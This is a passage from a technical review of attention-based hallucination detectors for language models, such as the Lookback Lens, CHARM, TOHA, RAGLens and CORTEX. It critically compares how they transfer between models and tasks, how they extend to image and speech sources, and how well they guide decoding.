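The two experiments used different information, so the aligned baseline's 57.1% does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result. Chuang and colleagues had both models process the same text, so they could observe how the heads varied together over many examples. Bar-Shalom and colleagues wanted a method that works on a new model immediately, without paired text, so their alignment uses only each head's average ratio in the single response being scored.

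A head's average lookback ratio is weak evidence of what the head does. Two heads can both average 0.3 even if one head's ratio rises when the answer is supported and the other's falls. Matching by averages can mistake one for the other, while a regression on paired text can tell them apart. Lookback ratios also tend to rise as an answer grows, so the same model's heads could be matched differently in a short answer and a long one.

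The alignment also drops many heads. Its reference is the training model with the fewest heads per layer, which is Qwen2.5-3B unless that is the model being tested. Qwen2.5-3B has 16 heads per layer, so 24 of the 40 heads in each Llama-2-13B layer have no match and are dropped, whereas the regression used all 40.

Finally, the regression linked two models from the same family, while the pooled detector had to cover three families at once. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test the regression, so nobody has shown whether it would work between families such as Llama and Qwen. It would be harder to set up there because the two families tokenize text differently, but averaging over spans with the same wording would solve this problem. The 2024 result shows that a lookback detector can transfer between closely related models with paired text, but according to the 2026 result, it doesn't transfer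 by default.

### One model reading another's text

The observer approach avoids the need to match attention heads between models. A separate model with fixed parameters processes the source followed by the finished text, and the detector uses that model's internals instead of those of the model that generated the text. This requires no access to the generating model, so it also works on text from closed models.

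In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemma-2 models as readers. Their detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the reader's hidden state at the final full stop. They also fitted a Lookback Lens to the reader's attention, averaging each head's lookback ratio over the last sentence.

They tested both on CNN/DM, XSum and their own dataset, ContraTales, a set of short stories that end in a logical contradiction. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years but goes to the barber for a haircut. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that get flagged.

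On news, the probe scored 0.99 on CNN/DM and 0.97 on XSum, and the Lookback Lens scored 5 to 8 points lower. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75 and the Lookback Lens 0.48. If half the endings are contradictory, flagging every one would score 0.67, so the Lookback Lens was useless there and the probe was only moderately good. A larger reader, Gemma-2-27B, raised the probe's score to 0.84.

Much of this failure comes from how lookback features work. The correct version of Jack's story ends "to get scalp oil" and the contradictory one "to get a haircut". The text is identical up to those last few words, so the reader's lookback ratios are too, and averaging over the sentence dilutes the difference at the end. The probe instead uses only the final full stop, by which point the reader has processed the whole sentence. A contradiction of this kind also depends on one word near the start of the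 story, and total attention to the story may hardly change.

The news scores are probably too high. GPT-4.1 models wrote both the supported and the hallucinated sentences, and were told to invent a detail in the hallucinated ones. A baseline that measured only how many words and phrases a sentence shared with the article got an F1 of 0.78 on CNN/DM. Its F1 dropped to 0.42 when O'Neill and colleagues trained it on one news dataset and tested it on the other, while the probe's score fell very little, so the probe isn't relying only on shared wording. They still caution that requested errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

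#### Steering with the probe

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, then added its direction to that layer at the start of generation while the same model summarized news articles. A strong push toward hallucination produced unsupported content in 86% of summaries, according to GPT-4.1. An equally strong push the other way reduced this to 35%, but 84% of the summaries it produced were repetitive.

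They take this as evidence that the direction represents hallucination and causally affects it. The direction does affect the output, but it may partly represent something simpler, such as whether text is new or repeated. When they ran a probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as *least* hallucinated consistently contained repetition. A model that repeats itself makes fewer new claims, so it has fewer chances to get one wrong. The experiment also changed hidden states rather than attention, so it doesn't test whether attending to the source prevents errors.

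#### Does attention mean more on a model's own text?

The observer approach conflicts with the view of Chuang and colleagues that a model's attention is more informative on text the model generated itself. Their view is plausible, since an observer model's attention has no influence on text that already exists. If that attention is informative, it must be because the observer model processes supported and unsupported text differently.

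Their own transfer experiment comes closest to a direct test, because the 13B model processed text generated by the 7B model. On predefined spans, the detector trained on the 13B model scored 84.0% and 84.3% on a new task, about the same as the 85.3% and 82.0% for the detector trained on the 7B model. On windows, the 13B detector scored 60.4% and 60.8%, compared with 66.1% and 66.0% for the 7B detector. Only the window scores support the team's view, and the difference in model size could have affected both the window and span results.

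More recent work shows that readers can detect natural errors too. *FlashAttention with Statistics* used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as readers. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, seven simple attention statistics gave F1 scores of 0.57 for the smallest reader and 0.55 for the largest, about the same as features from the hidden states. Combining the two raised the scores to 0.64 and 0.60. On the other two benchmarks, hidden states were clearly better than attention alone. In the 12 combinations of reader and benchmark, adding attention statistics to hidden states significantly improved F1 in six and never significantly lowered it.

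A small model can therefore check a much larger model's output, and its attention provides some information that its hidden states don't. But processing every text with the same model doesn't ensure that a detector will work on new data. The simplified lookback detector that fell to 51% across HaluBench's sources used Qwen3-8B throughout.

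## How does it compare with later detectors?

Later detectors often score higher than the Lookback Lens in tests on the same data, but the lead is sometimes small and doesn't always hold on other tasks. Many newer papers leave the Lookback Lens out of their comparisons, though the studies of AggTruth, SinkProbe and LEMON, covered above, include it, as do three of the studies below. The papers use different data, labels and units of scoring, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

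### Using more of the attention pattern

The lookback ratio reduces each head's attention at a token to one number. CHARM, a detector by Frasca and colleagues, keeps the individual attention weights. It represents the prompt and response as a graph with one node per token. It links two tokens if at least one head, at the later token, gives more than 0.05 of its attention to the earlier one. Each link carries the weights from all the heads, or 1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each node carries the token's attention to itself.

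A graph neural network then updates every node with information from the earlier tokens linked to it:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{up}\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j}\text{msg}(h_j, x_{ij}, p_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers for token $i$, $x_{ij}$ holds the attention weights on the link from token $j$, and $p_{ij}$ marks whether token $j$ is in the prompt or the response. "msg" and "up" are small neural networks. After one to three rounds of updates, a final network gives each token a hallucination score.

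Frasca and colleagues prove that one round is enough to reproduce the lookback ratio:

1. The message network uses the marker to copy attention weights on prompt tokens into one set of slots and weights on response tokens into another. It also passes on the marker.
2. Adding up the messages gives each head's total attention on the prompt and on the response. Adding up the markers gives the number of tokens in each.
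3. The update network divides the totals by the counts and forms the ratio. A small network can't divide exactly, but a standard theorem says it can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as needed. The result therefore holds for prompts and responses up to some maximum length.

The proof assumes that the graph keeps every link, which wasn't true in the experiments. The 0.05 cut-off removed attention spread thinly over the source, as LEMON's cut-off does. (The experiments also averaged the messages instead of adding them, but this divides the totals and counts by the same number, so the argument still works.)

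CHARM seems to work nearly as well without the missing weights. On Natural Questions, its area under the precision-recall curve was 40.1% with a cut-off of 0.001 and 40.3% with 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, which removed more than 99% of the possible links, it was 38.4%. A few strong links therefore contain nearly all the information CHARM uses, and a head's diffuse attention to the source adds little.

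The table compares CHARM with the tuned Lookback Lens on single tokens, using the clean data split described earlier. "P–R" is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Detector | Questions, AUROC | Questions, P–R | Summaries, AUROC | Summaries, P–R | Questions → summaries, AUROC | Summaries → questions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 71.9 | 34.3 | 74.4 | 19.7 | 68.6 | 62.0 |
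| CHARM | 74.8 | 40.3 | 75.4 | 22.7 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| CHARM with hidden states | 72.2 | 35.5 | 70.9 | 19.8 | – | – |

CHARM outperforms the Lookback Lens on the task it was trained on, most clearly on question answering. On a new task, it is 4.5 points behind in one direction of transfer and 3.5 points ahead in the other, so its extra flexibility hasn't solved the transfer problem.

Adding hidden states made CHARM worse on both datasets. It helped on two tests without a source document, raising AUROC from 70.4% to 77.8% on a test of gender bias and from 76.5% to 80.8% on maths problems. This fits the original reason for using attention, which was expected to be most informative when the model has a source document.

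#### Attention within the answer

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, leave out attention to the source altogether and use only the attention among the answer's own tokens. For each token and head, they compute three features:

- *Average incoming attention* is how much attention the token receives from itself and the tokens after it. For token $j$ in an answer of $T$ tokens, it is $\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} i\,\alpha_{ij}$. Multiplying by $i$ makes up for the fact that later tokens divide their attention among more words.
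- *Incoming entropy* measures how evenly that attention is spread over the tokens it comes from.
- *Outgoing entropy* measures how evenly the token spreads its own attention over the answer so far.

The idea is that later tokens may attend little to an unreliable token, or that only a few neighbouring tokens in the same invented phrase attend to it. Two of the features depend on later tokens, so the method suits finished text. A small transformer processes the features for the whole answer, and a final layer labels the tokens jointly, which makes neighbouring tokens more likely to get the same label.

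Ogasa and Arase ran responses from all six RAGTruth models through Llama-3-8B. They compared their detector with the Lookback Lens and with a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to list hallucinated spans. The scores are token-level F1, in percent.

| Detector | Question answering | Business write-ups | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view features | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
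| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Lookback Lens, single tokens | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Much of the Lookback Lens's low F1 here probably comes from its cut-off. F1 depends on which tokens a detector flags, and a logistic regression normally flags a token only if its predicted probability of hallucination is above 50%. Hallucinated tokens are rare, so a classifier trained without balanced class weights seldom predicts a probability that high. In question answering, the eight-token version found only 12.6% of the hallucinated tokens, and a lower cut-off would have found more. But 54.3% of the tokens this version flagged were hallucinated, compared with 47.7% for the multi-view detector.

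Ogasa and Arase also conclude that the Lookback Lens overfitted the majority class. They suggest it struggles with long sources too, since the write-ups and summaries have longer inputs. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would help separate the two explanations, but they report only precision, recall and F1. Adding the lookback ratio to their own features brought no improvement, which is stronger evidence against it.

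Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to should correct for tokens that get a lot of attention but contribute little, but it made little difference in this test. F1 rose from 42.7% to 44.5% on summaries and fell slightly on the other two tasks.

#### Tracing a path back to the prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOHA, a detector that accounts for words that depend on the source indirectly, through earlier words in the answer. For each attention head, TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them, and sets all distances within the prompt to zero. It then finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The head's score is the total length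 of these links divided by the number of answer tokens, and a higher score suggests hallucination. Bazarova and colleagues define the score using topology, the mathematics of shape and connection, and prove that it can be calculated this way.

Suppose the first answer token gives 0.7 of its attention to one source word, so its distance from the prompt is 0.3. The second gives 0.8 to the first answer token and no more than 0.1 to any source word. Its shortest link is therefore to the first token, with a length of 0.2, so the total length is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. The second token would have a low lookback ratio because most of its attention goes to the first answer token, but TOHA treats it as closely connected to the source through that token.

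Like CHARM, TOHA uses strong links to individual tokens. When a head spreads its attention thinly over the source, every source token is almost the maximum distance away.

The final score is an average over at most ten heads, chosen using a small set of labelled examples. Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B were consistently among the best at separating hallucinated from supported answers across the datasets examined. The Lookback Lens needs many more heads, which may mean path length is a cleaner measure for a single head than the lookback ratio.

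TOHA's results vary widely by dataset. For whole responses by Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 90% on CoQA (questions in a conversation), 87% on SQuAD and 68% on XSum. On RAGTruth it was only 65% for questions and 56% for summaries, where a simple measure of the model's uncertainty scored 65% and 59%. The study compared TOHA with eight other methods, but not with the Lookback Lens. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), describes HalluZig, a related topological detector that tracks how the structure of the attention graph changes from layer to layer.

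### A separate ratio for each retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation the source is often several passages, and a single ratio doesn't show which of them the model attended to. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, compute one for each passage $c_i$:

$$LR(c_i) = \frac{K \cdot A(c_i)}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{output})}$$

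Here $A$ is a head's average attention per token and $K$ is the number of passages, which was ten. The method averages each ratio over the whole answer, so with Llama-3-8B the logistic regression has 10,240 inputs, ten for each head. A filter first removes passages that are unlikely to come from the right document, and their entries become zero.

The team tested the method on Natural Questions and the 12 datasets in RAGBench, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the answers. They sorted the datasets into four groups, trained a detector on each group and tested it on all four. The per-passage detector had an AUROC of at most 77%, while a detector using the original whole-prompt ratio reached 82%. The whole-prompt detector led by up to 12 points, especially when the detectors were tested on a group they weren't trained on.

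Overfitting may be one reason, since the per-passage detector had only about 4,000 training examples for its 10,240 coefficients. But when Geissler and colleagues averaged the passage ratios to return to one input per head, still no test score exceeded 77%. They attribute the remaining gap to attention on the system prompt and the question, which only the original ratio counts as looking back.

They suspect that this attention gives the classifier clues about the topic, not about whether the answer is supported. The classifier might learn, for example, that answers about finance are often wrong. That would have been useful in their data, because with filtered passages, GPT-3.5 accepted only about half of the answers in the two financial datasets and more than three-quarters in several others. The two financial datasets were also in different groups, so the clue could have carried over from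 one group to another.

For this reason, Geissler and colleagues recommend the per-passage ratio despite its lower scores. Their concern is legitimate, but they didn't show that their version does better on an unfamiliar topic, and the original did better in their tests across groups.

Matys and colleagues suspected that the Lookback Lens failed on questions in the AggTruth study because counting the whole prompt makes the detector less robust. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, however, counting the whole prompt improved transfer. Both could be right if the prompt's wording stayed the same across their datasets, because the suspected weakness appears when the wording changes.

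### Detectors that use hidden states

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that makes hidden states easier to interpret. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature that raises the hallucination score is active on unsupported numbers and dates, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. Another feature, which lowers the score, is active on important words that the source supports.

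RAGLens takes each feature's highest value in the answer. If a feature is active on only one token out of 100, averaging would shrink its signal to a hundredth, while the highest value preserves it in full. The detector then keeps the features most informative about the labels, passes each through its own learned curve and adds up the results.

On RAGTruth, RAGLens achieved an AUROC of 84% on responses from Llama-2-7B and 90% on those from Llama-2-13B. On Dolly, another set of human-labelled responses, the figures were 88% and 86%. These were the highest scores in a large comparison that included ReDeEP, a detector discussed later, but not the Lookback Lens.

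The RAGTruth figures combine all three tasks, which can make a detector look better than it is. By Ogasa and Arase's count, 64% of the business write-ups in the test set contain a hallucination, compared with 23% of the summaries and 18% of the answers. A detector that recognised only the task, and scored every write-up above every summary and every summary above every answer, would have an AUROC of about 73%. RAGLens does much more than recognise the task, since it scores 82 to 88% within each task when trained on that task. But the differences between tasks still make pooled results hard to compare with single-task results, such as TOHA's.

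RAGLens also loses accuracy on new tasks, though in a different pattern from the Lookback Lens, so poor transfer is not specific to attention-based detectors. With Llama-2-7B, a detector trained on summaries scored 82.5% on questions, only six points below one trained on questions. On summaries, a detector trained on questions scored 11 points below one trained on summaries, and a detector trained on business write-ups scored 54%.

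#### The same answer with and without the source

All the detectors so far look for signs that the source influenced the answer. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, measure its influence more directly by taking the source away. An open model processes the finished answer twice, once with the question and source and once with the question alone. For each answer token, they subtract one final-layer hidden state from the other:

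$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with source}} - h_i^{\text{without source}}$$

CORTEX is based on the hypothesis that the source changes the hidden states of supported tokens more coherently than those of hallucinated tokens. A classifier learns the difference from labelled examples. Like the observer methods described earlier, CORTEX works on answers from closed models.

As with TOHA, the team wanted to allow for words that depend on the source through earlier words. They therefore give the classifier a second input, which subtracts the change already present in the earlier answer tokens, weighted by attention:

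$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

Finally, they smooth the token scores to remove isolated spikes, since human annotators usually mark whole phrases. The smoothing assumes that two neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability 0.993.

On RAGTruth's question-answering task, CORTEX had a token-level AUROC of 92 to 94%, depending on which of three models processed the text. RAGLens, adapted to score single tokens, had 89 to 91%. The gap was wider in average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve: CORTEX had 55 to 59% and RAGLens had 42 to 46%. The comparison did not include the Lookback Lens.

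Part of CORTEX's lead comes from smoothing, which would work with any token-level detector. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, average precision was 47.3% for the plain difference, 53.4% with the second input added, and 59.4% with smoothing as well. RAGLens scored 45.8% without smoothing, so CORTEX's lead is 13.6 points with smoothing and 7.6 without it. The two detectors were closer on whole answers, and RAGLens was ahead with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader.

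### When the source is an image

Models that describe images convert the image into tokens and place them in the input alongside the text. A detector can therefore measure attention to the image the same way it measures attention to a document. In *LOOKBACK*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) compute a visual lookback score, $A_t$, for each generated token by averaging the share of attention on the image over all heads and layers. Unlike the lookback ratio, this score isn't adjusted for length and needs no trained classifier.

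They use it to choose the best of several answers, so their results don't directly measure error detection. Each token's score combines $A_t$ with $p_t$, the probability the model gave to the token:

$$u_t = \log p_t + \alpha \log A_t$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much image attention counts. The answer's score is an average of $u_t$ that gives more weight to tokens with high image attention, which tend to be nouns, adjectives and numbers.

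Cho and colleagues added image attention because they found that a model's confidence depended little on the image. When they ranked 25 candidate answers by confidence, removing the image left the top choice unchanged in 36 to 64% of cases, compared with 4% expected by chance. So confidence largely reflects how plausible the text is by itself.

Averaged over four benchmarks, the combined score beat random choice by 3 to 3.5 points for each of three models, and beat the best competing method by 0.7 to 1.7 points. In a control experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B, scoring the same candidates with a random image instead of the right one removed at least 90% of the gain over random choice. This is good evidence that the score uses the image. In most of the remaining errors, the model mentioned the right things but got wrong how they related or compared.

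The lookback ratio measures the share of attention on the context, while the Prelim Attention Score in *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measures attention to the generated text. It sums the attention from an object word to the text generated so far, averaged over the heads in the first layer. A high score suggests that the object isn't in the image. Without any training, the score detected these hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 84 to 86% for three models on two image datasets.

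The team also tested dependence on the image more directly, by swapping in other images and measuring how the model's prediction of an object changed. The best version of this test averaged 82.2%, compared with 85.0% for the attention score, and it needed an extra run of the model for every substitute image. Both results fit the idea that hallucinated objects depend less on the image.

However, Chen and colleagues found that a similar score mostly tracked a word's position in the caption, so the image-swapping test is better evidence that the model was ignoring the image, even though its AUROC is lower.

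Where attention falls in the image may also matter. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention is scattered across the image for hallucinated words and concentrated on particular regions for supported ones. A measure of total image attention would miss this difference.

### When the source is a recording

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) adapts the lookback ratio to speech models, where the source is the audio. Its measure, AudioRatio, divides each head's total attention on the audio by its total attention on the audio and the generated text. Unlike the lookback ratio, AudioRatio leaves out the written instructions and uses totals instead of averages per token. A logistic regression then combines the heads' ratios, as in the Lookback Lens.

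AudioRatio was trained on 40,000 transcriptions from VoxPopuli, a set of recordings in several languages, and compared with measures of the model's uncertainty. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for AudioRatio and the best uncertainty measure in each test. The comparison did not include the original Lookback Lens.

| Test | Voxtral-3B, AudioRatio | Voxtral-3B, uncertainty | Qwen-2-Audio, AudioRatio | Qwen-2-Audio, uncertainty |
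|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, VoxPopuli | 67 | 44 | 56 | 49 |
| Transcription, phone calls | 58 | 59 | 60 | 69 |
| Translation, after training on translation | 38 | 17 | 39 | 25 |

AudioRatio works well on the kind of recording it was trained on but no longer outperforms the other detectors on noisy phone calls. Its cut-off for flagging hallucinations also worked poorly on these calls. With Qwen-2-Audio, the detector flagged 67% of the phone-call transcriptions, although only 21% contained a hallucination.

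Detection transferred even less well from transcription to translation. A detector that combined AudioRatio with three other attention measures scored only 15% for Qwen-2-Audio and 8% for Voxtral-3B, where guessing would score about 5%. This may be partly because the team defined hallucinations by transcription errors in one task and by the lowest translation-quality scores in the other. The two tasks also shared only about a fifth of their 50 most important AudioRatio heads, though some of that difference could be due to correlated heads, since a classifier may pick different heads that carry the same information.

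*From Attention to Semantics* (2026), which studies descriptions of sounds, also tests whether the content of the attended audio supports the generated words. In principle, this could catch errors where the model attends to the right part of a recording but names the wrong sound. Measuring only the amount of attention could easily miss these errors.

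## How does a detector choose among candidate continuations?

Chuang and colleagues used the Lookback Lens to choose among candidate continuations as Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote XSum summaries. This raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged free of hallucination from 49.0% to 58.6%. The gain on question answering was smaller, and the detector may have contributed little to it.

### Why the detector can't reweight single tokens

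Classifier-guided methods often work by adjusting the probabilities of the next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, did this for attributes such as formality and topic. At each step, the system takes the 200 most probable next tokens and adds each in turn to the text so far. A classifier then estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute $a$. By Bayes' rule, multiplying this estimate by the language model's own probability gives the right weight for each token:

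$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The system rescales the products so that they sum to 1, and samples from the result.

In the earlier example, the answer reads "Revenue fell by". Suppose the model gives "15" a probability of 0.3, "50" a probability of 0.6, and everything else 0.1 in total. If a classifier scores these at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.27, 0.06 and 0.05. After rescaling these to sum to 1, "15" has a probability of 0.71 and "50" has a probability of 0.16.

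The Lookback Lens can't do this because, as explained earlier, its lookback ratios are the same for every possible next token. Every token therefore gets the same score $c$, and rescaling cancels it:

$$\frac{c\,P(x_i)}{\sum_j c\,P(x_j)} = P(x_i)$$

In the example, "50" would stay at 0.6 whatever the detector's score.

The attention does differ one step later, once the chosen token is part of the input. A system could try eight candidates for the next token, run the model one step further on each, and compare the new ratios. For each token kept, this would take about as much computation as Chuang and colleagues' method. But each score would depend on noisy ratios from a single step. Longer drafts let the detector average over several steps.

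### The algorithm

Chuang and colleagues generate text in chunks of eight tokens:

1. The model independently samples eight candidate chunks that continue the text so far. The temperature is 0.9, and at each step the model samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% (top-p or nucleus sampling).
2. For each candidate, the system averages every head's lookback ratio over the chunk.
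3. The Lookback Lens turns these averages into a probability that the chunk is supported.
4. The system appends the candidate with the highest probability and discards the other seven.
5. It repeats the process until the model produces its end-of-text token or reaches the maximum length.

With $\bar{\mathbf{v}}^{\,j}$ for the averaged ratios of candidate $C_j$ and $\mathcal{F}$ for the detector, the choice is

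$$C^* = \arg\max_{C_j} \mathcal{F}(\bar{\mathbf{v}}^{\,j})$$

Only the ranking of the candidates matters, so the method needs no cut-off for what counts as a hallucination. This avoids the problem in Ogasa and Arase's comparison, where the detector's standard cut-off missed most hallucinated tokens.

Ranking candidates at the same point also removes the effect of position. All eight start from the same place and have the same length, unless one ends early, so the length factor in the lookback ratio is the same for all of them. A detector that only tracked position would score them all the same. If selecting candidates with the Lookback Lens works better than chance, its scores must reflect something other than position. Any part of its AUROC that comes from position does not help rank the candidates.

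The candidates also share the text before the chunk, so the first of their eight sets of ratios is identical, and only the other seven can distinguish them. As noted earlier, the last token of a chunk doesn't affect that chunk's score. It doesn't affect the next choice either, because all the candidates in the next round follow it.

### The invented $100m

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the method with an XSum article about the Forbes list of highest-paid female musicians. With greedy decoding, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote that Beyoncé had earned an estimated $100m (£64m) in the past year. The article gives no such figure, but it lists Taylor Swift's earnings as $64m, which may be the source of part of the error.

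With guided decoding, the detector scored these candidates at two points in the summary:

| Point in the summary | What the candidate says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Beyoncé had the biggest year of her career | 0.99 |
| Opening | Beyoncé came first on the list | 0.97 |
| Opening | Beyoncé earned an estimated $30m | 0.65 |
| Later | This was thanks to endorsement deals and her surprise album | 0.94 |
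| Later | She earned an estimated $80m overall | 0.12 |
| Later | She earned an estimated $100m overall | 0.05 |

The system kept the highest-scoring candidate each time, so none of the invented totals reached the summary. (These chunks are about 16 tokens long, not eight.) It rejected the invented $30m only because other candidates scored higher. The $30m candidate's score of 0.65 would have passed a detector with a cut-off of 0.5.

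The chosen text isn't fully faithful either. The summary says Beyoncé's endorsement deals and surprise album brought in an average of $2.4m per city. In the article, the $2.4m comes from her concerts, while the deals and the album helped her to the top of the list. The detector still gave this chunk a score of 0.94. As in the 3D ultrasound example from RAGTruth, the pieces all come from the source but are connected incorrectly.

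### Results with Llama-2-7B-Chat

Chuang and colleagues used a detector trained on CNN/DM summaries for all three tests, so the articles in XSum were new to it, as were the tasks in Natural Questions and MT-Bench. In each of MT-Bench's 80 two-turn conversations, GPT-3.5 provided the first answer and Llama 2 wrote the second.

The table compares greedy decoding with decoding guided by different detectors, each choosing among eight candidates of eight tokens each. XSum and Natural Questions scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores are ratings from 1 to 10.

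| Guided by | XSum | Natural Questions | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 | 5.10 |
| Entailment model, Vectara | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Entailment model, team's own | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 | 5.49 | 4.91 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 | 5.06 |
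| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 5.65 | 5.16 |

Lookback Lens guidance reduced the number of hallucinated summaries on XSum from 510 to 414 out of 1,000, a relative drop of 18.8%. The 9.6% in the paper's abstract is the same improvement in percentage points. With 1,000 summaries per method, the standard error of a difference is about 2.2 points, so the improvement is too large to attribute to the choice of articles.

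On XSum, guiding decoding with a detector based on hidden states did not improve the summaries, and guiding it with the team's own entailment model made them worse. Both were trained on the same data as the Lookback Lens.

Vectara's entailment model did as well as the Lookback Lens, but it was trained on about 731,000 examples, compared with 1,000 summaries for the Lookback Lens. The paper's main text describes the larger set as summarization examples, but its appendix lists FEVER and Vitamin C, which are for checking claims, and PAWS, which is for recognizing paraphrases. The Lookback Lens needs far fewer labeled examples, but they have to come from the model it will guide or a closely related one, while the entailment model works on text from any language model.

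The three-point gain on Natural Questions is harder to interpret. It means that about 80 more of the 2,655 answers contain an accepted answer string, whether or not the rest of the answer is supported. Every other detector in the table also improved the score, by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Two of the hidden-state classifiers came within eight questions of the Lookback Lens, although they had transferred poorly as detectors. Part of the gain may therefore come from sampling itself. For example, if sampled answers tend to be longer than greedy ones, they have more chances to contain the right string.

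On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rated overall quality, and GPT-4o rated faithfulness to the conversation on 50 non-maths prompts. The Lookback Lens left the quality rating unchanged and raised the faithfulness rating by 0.19, which is too small a change to mean much with 50 prompts. If ratings vary by two or three points from prompt to prompt, the standard error of each average alone is 0.3 to 0.4. The gap of more than half a point between the Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifiers is somewhat better evidence.

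### Chunk size

Longer chunks give the detector more evidence about each candidate, but they also make it harder to find a candidate without errors. If each token has a 2% chance of starting an error, a chunk is free of errors 92% of the time with four tokens, 85% with eight and 72% with 16. The system also makes fewer choices with longer chunks.

Chuang and colleagues tested all three lengths:

| Guided by | Natural Questions: 4 | 8 | 16 | XSum: 4 | 8 | 16 |
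|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 |
| Entailment model, Vectara | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 72.7 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 47.1 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.5 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The Lookback Lens beats greedy decoding in all six tests, and the paper concludes that the improvement is consistent across chunk sizes and that users don't need to tune this setting. But on XSum, the gain with four-token chunks is only 4.2 points, less than half the gain with eight-token chunks. On Natural Questions, the differences between chunk sizes are small enough to be noise.

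Vectara's entailment model is ahead on XSum at every chunk size, and its lead grows to 4.4 points with 16-token chunks. This makes sense because the model judges meaning, and a longer chunk is more likely to contain a complete claim. The two detectors perform about equally on summaries only with eight-token chunks.

### Guiding a larger model

Chuang and colleagues also guided Llama-2-13B-Chat, both with its own detector and with the 7B model's detector, after mapping the heads by regression. Chuang's thesis gives the results:

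| Guided by | XSum, detector trained on summaries | Natural Questions, detector trained on questions | Natural Questions, detector trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 52.9 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 13B detector | 57.9 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| 7B detector | 56.1 | 76.4 | 73.7 |

The 7B detector helped when the task stayed the same. When both the model and the task changed, it did slightly worse than greedy decoding (73.7% compared with 74.0%). Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the larger shift in the data. Even the 13B model's own detector gained only 0.8 points when the task changed.

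The gains on summaries were smaller for the 13B model than for the 7B model. The 7B detector's 3.2-point gain on XSum is only about one and a half standard errors, so alone it is weak evidence that the transferred detector helps. On Natural Questions, the 7B detector beat the 13B model's own detector by 0.8 points, which is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for a transferred detector to do better.

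On XSum, the guided 7B model scored 58.6% and the unguided 13B model scored 52.9%. Guidance can help more than using a larger model, though the guided model must sample eight times as many tokens as it keeps.

### How good does the detector have to be?

When a detector chooses between one supported and one unsupported candidate, its chance of picking the supported one equals its AUROC, provided the candidates resemble the test data. For the Lookback Lens on windows from a new task, that chance is 66%.

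With eight candidates, the result depends on how many of them are supported. The table gives a rough calculation for a detector with an AUROC of 66%, assuming that the scores of supported and unsupported candidates follow bell curves of equal width.

| Supported candidates, out of eight | Random choice is supported | Detector's choice is supported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 72% |
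| 1 | 13% | 26% |

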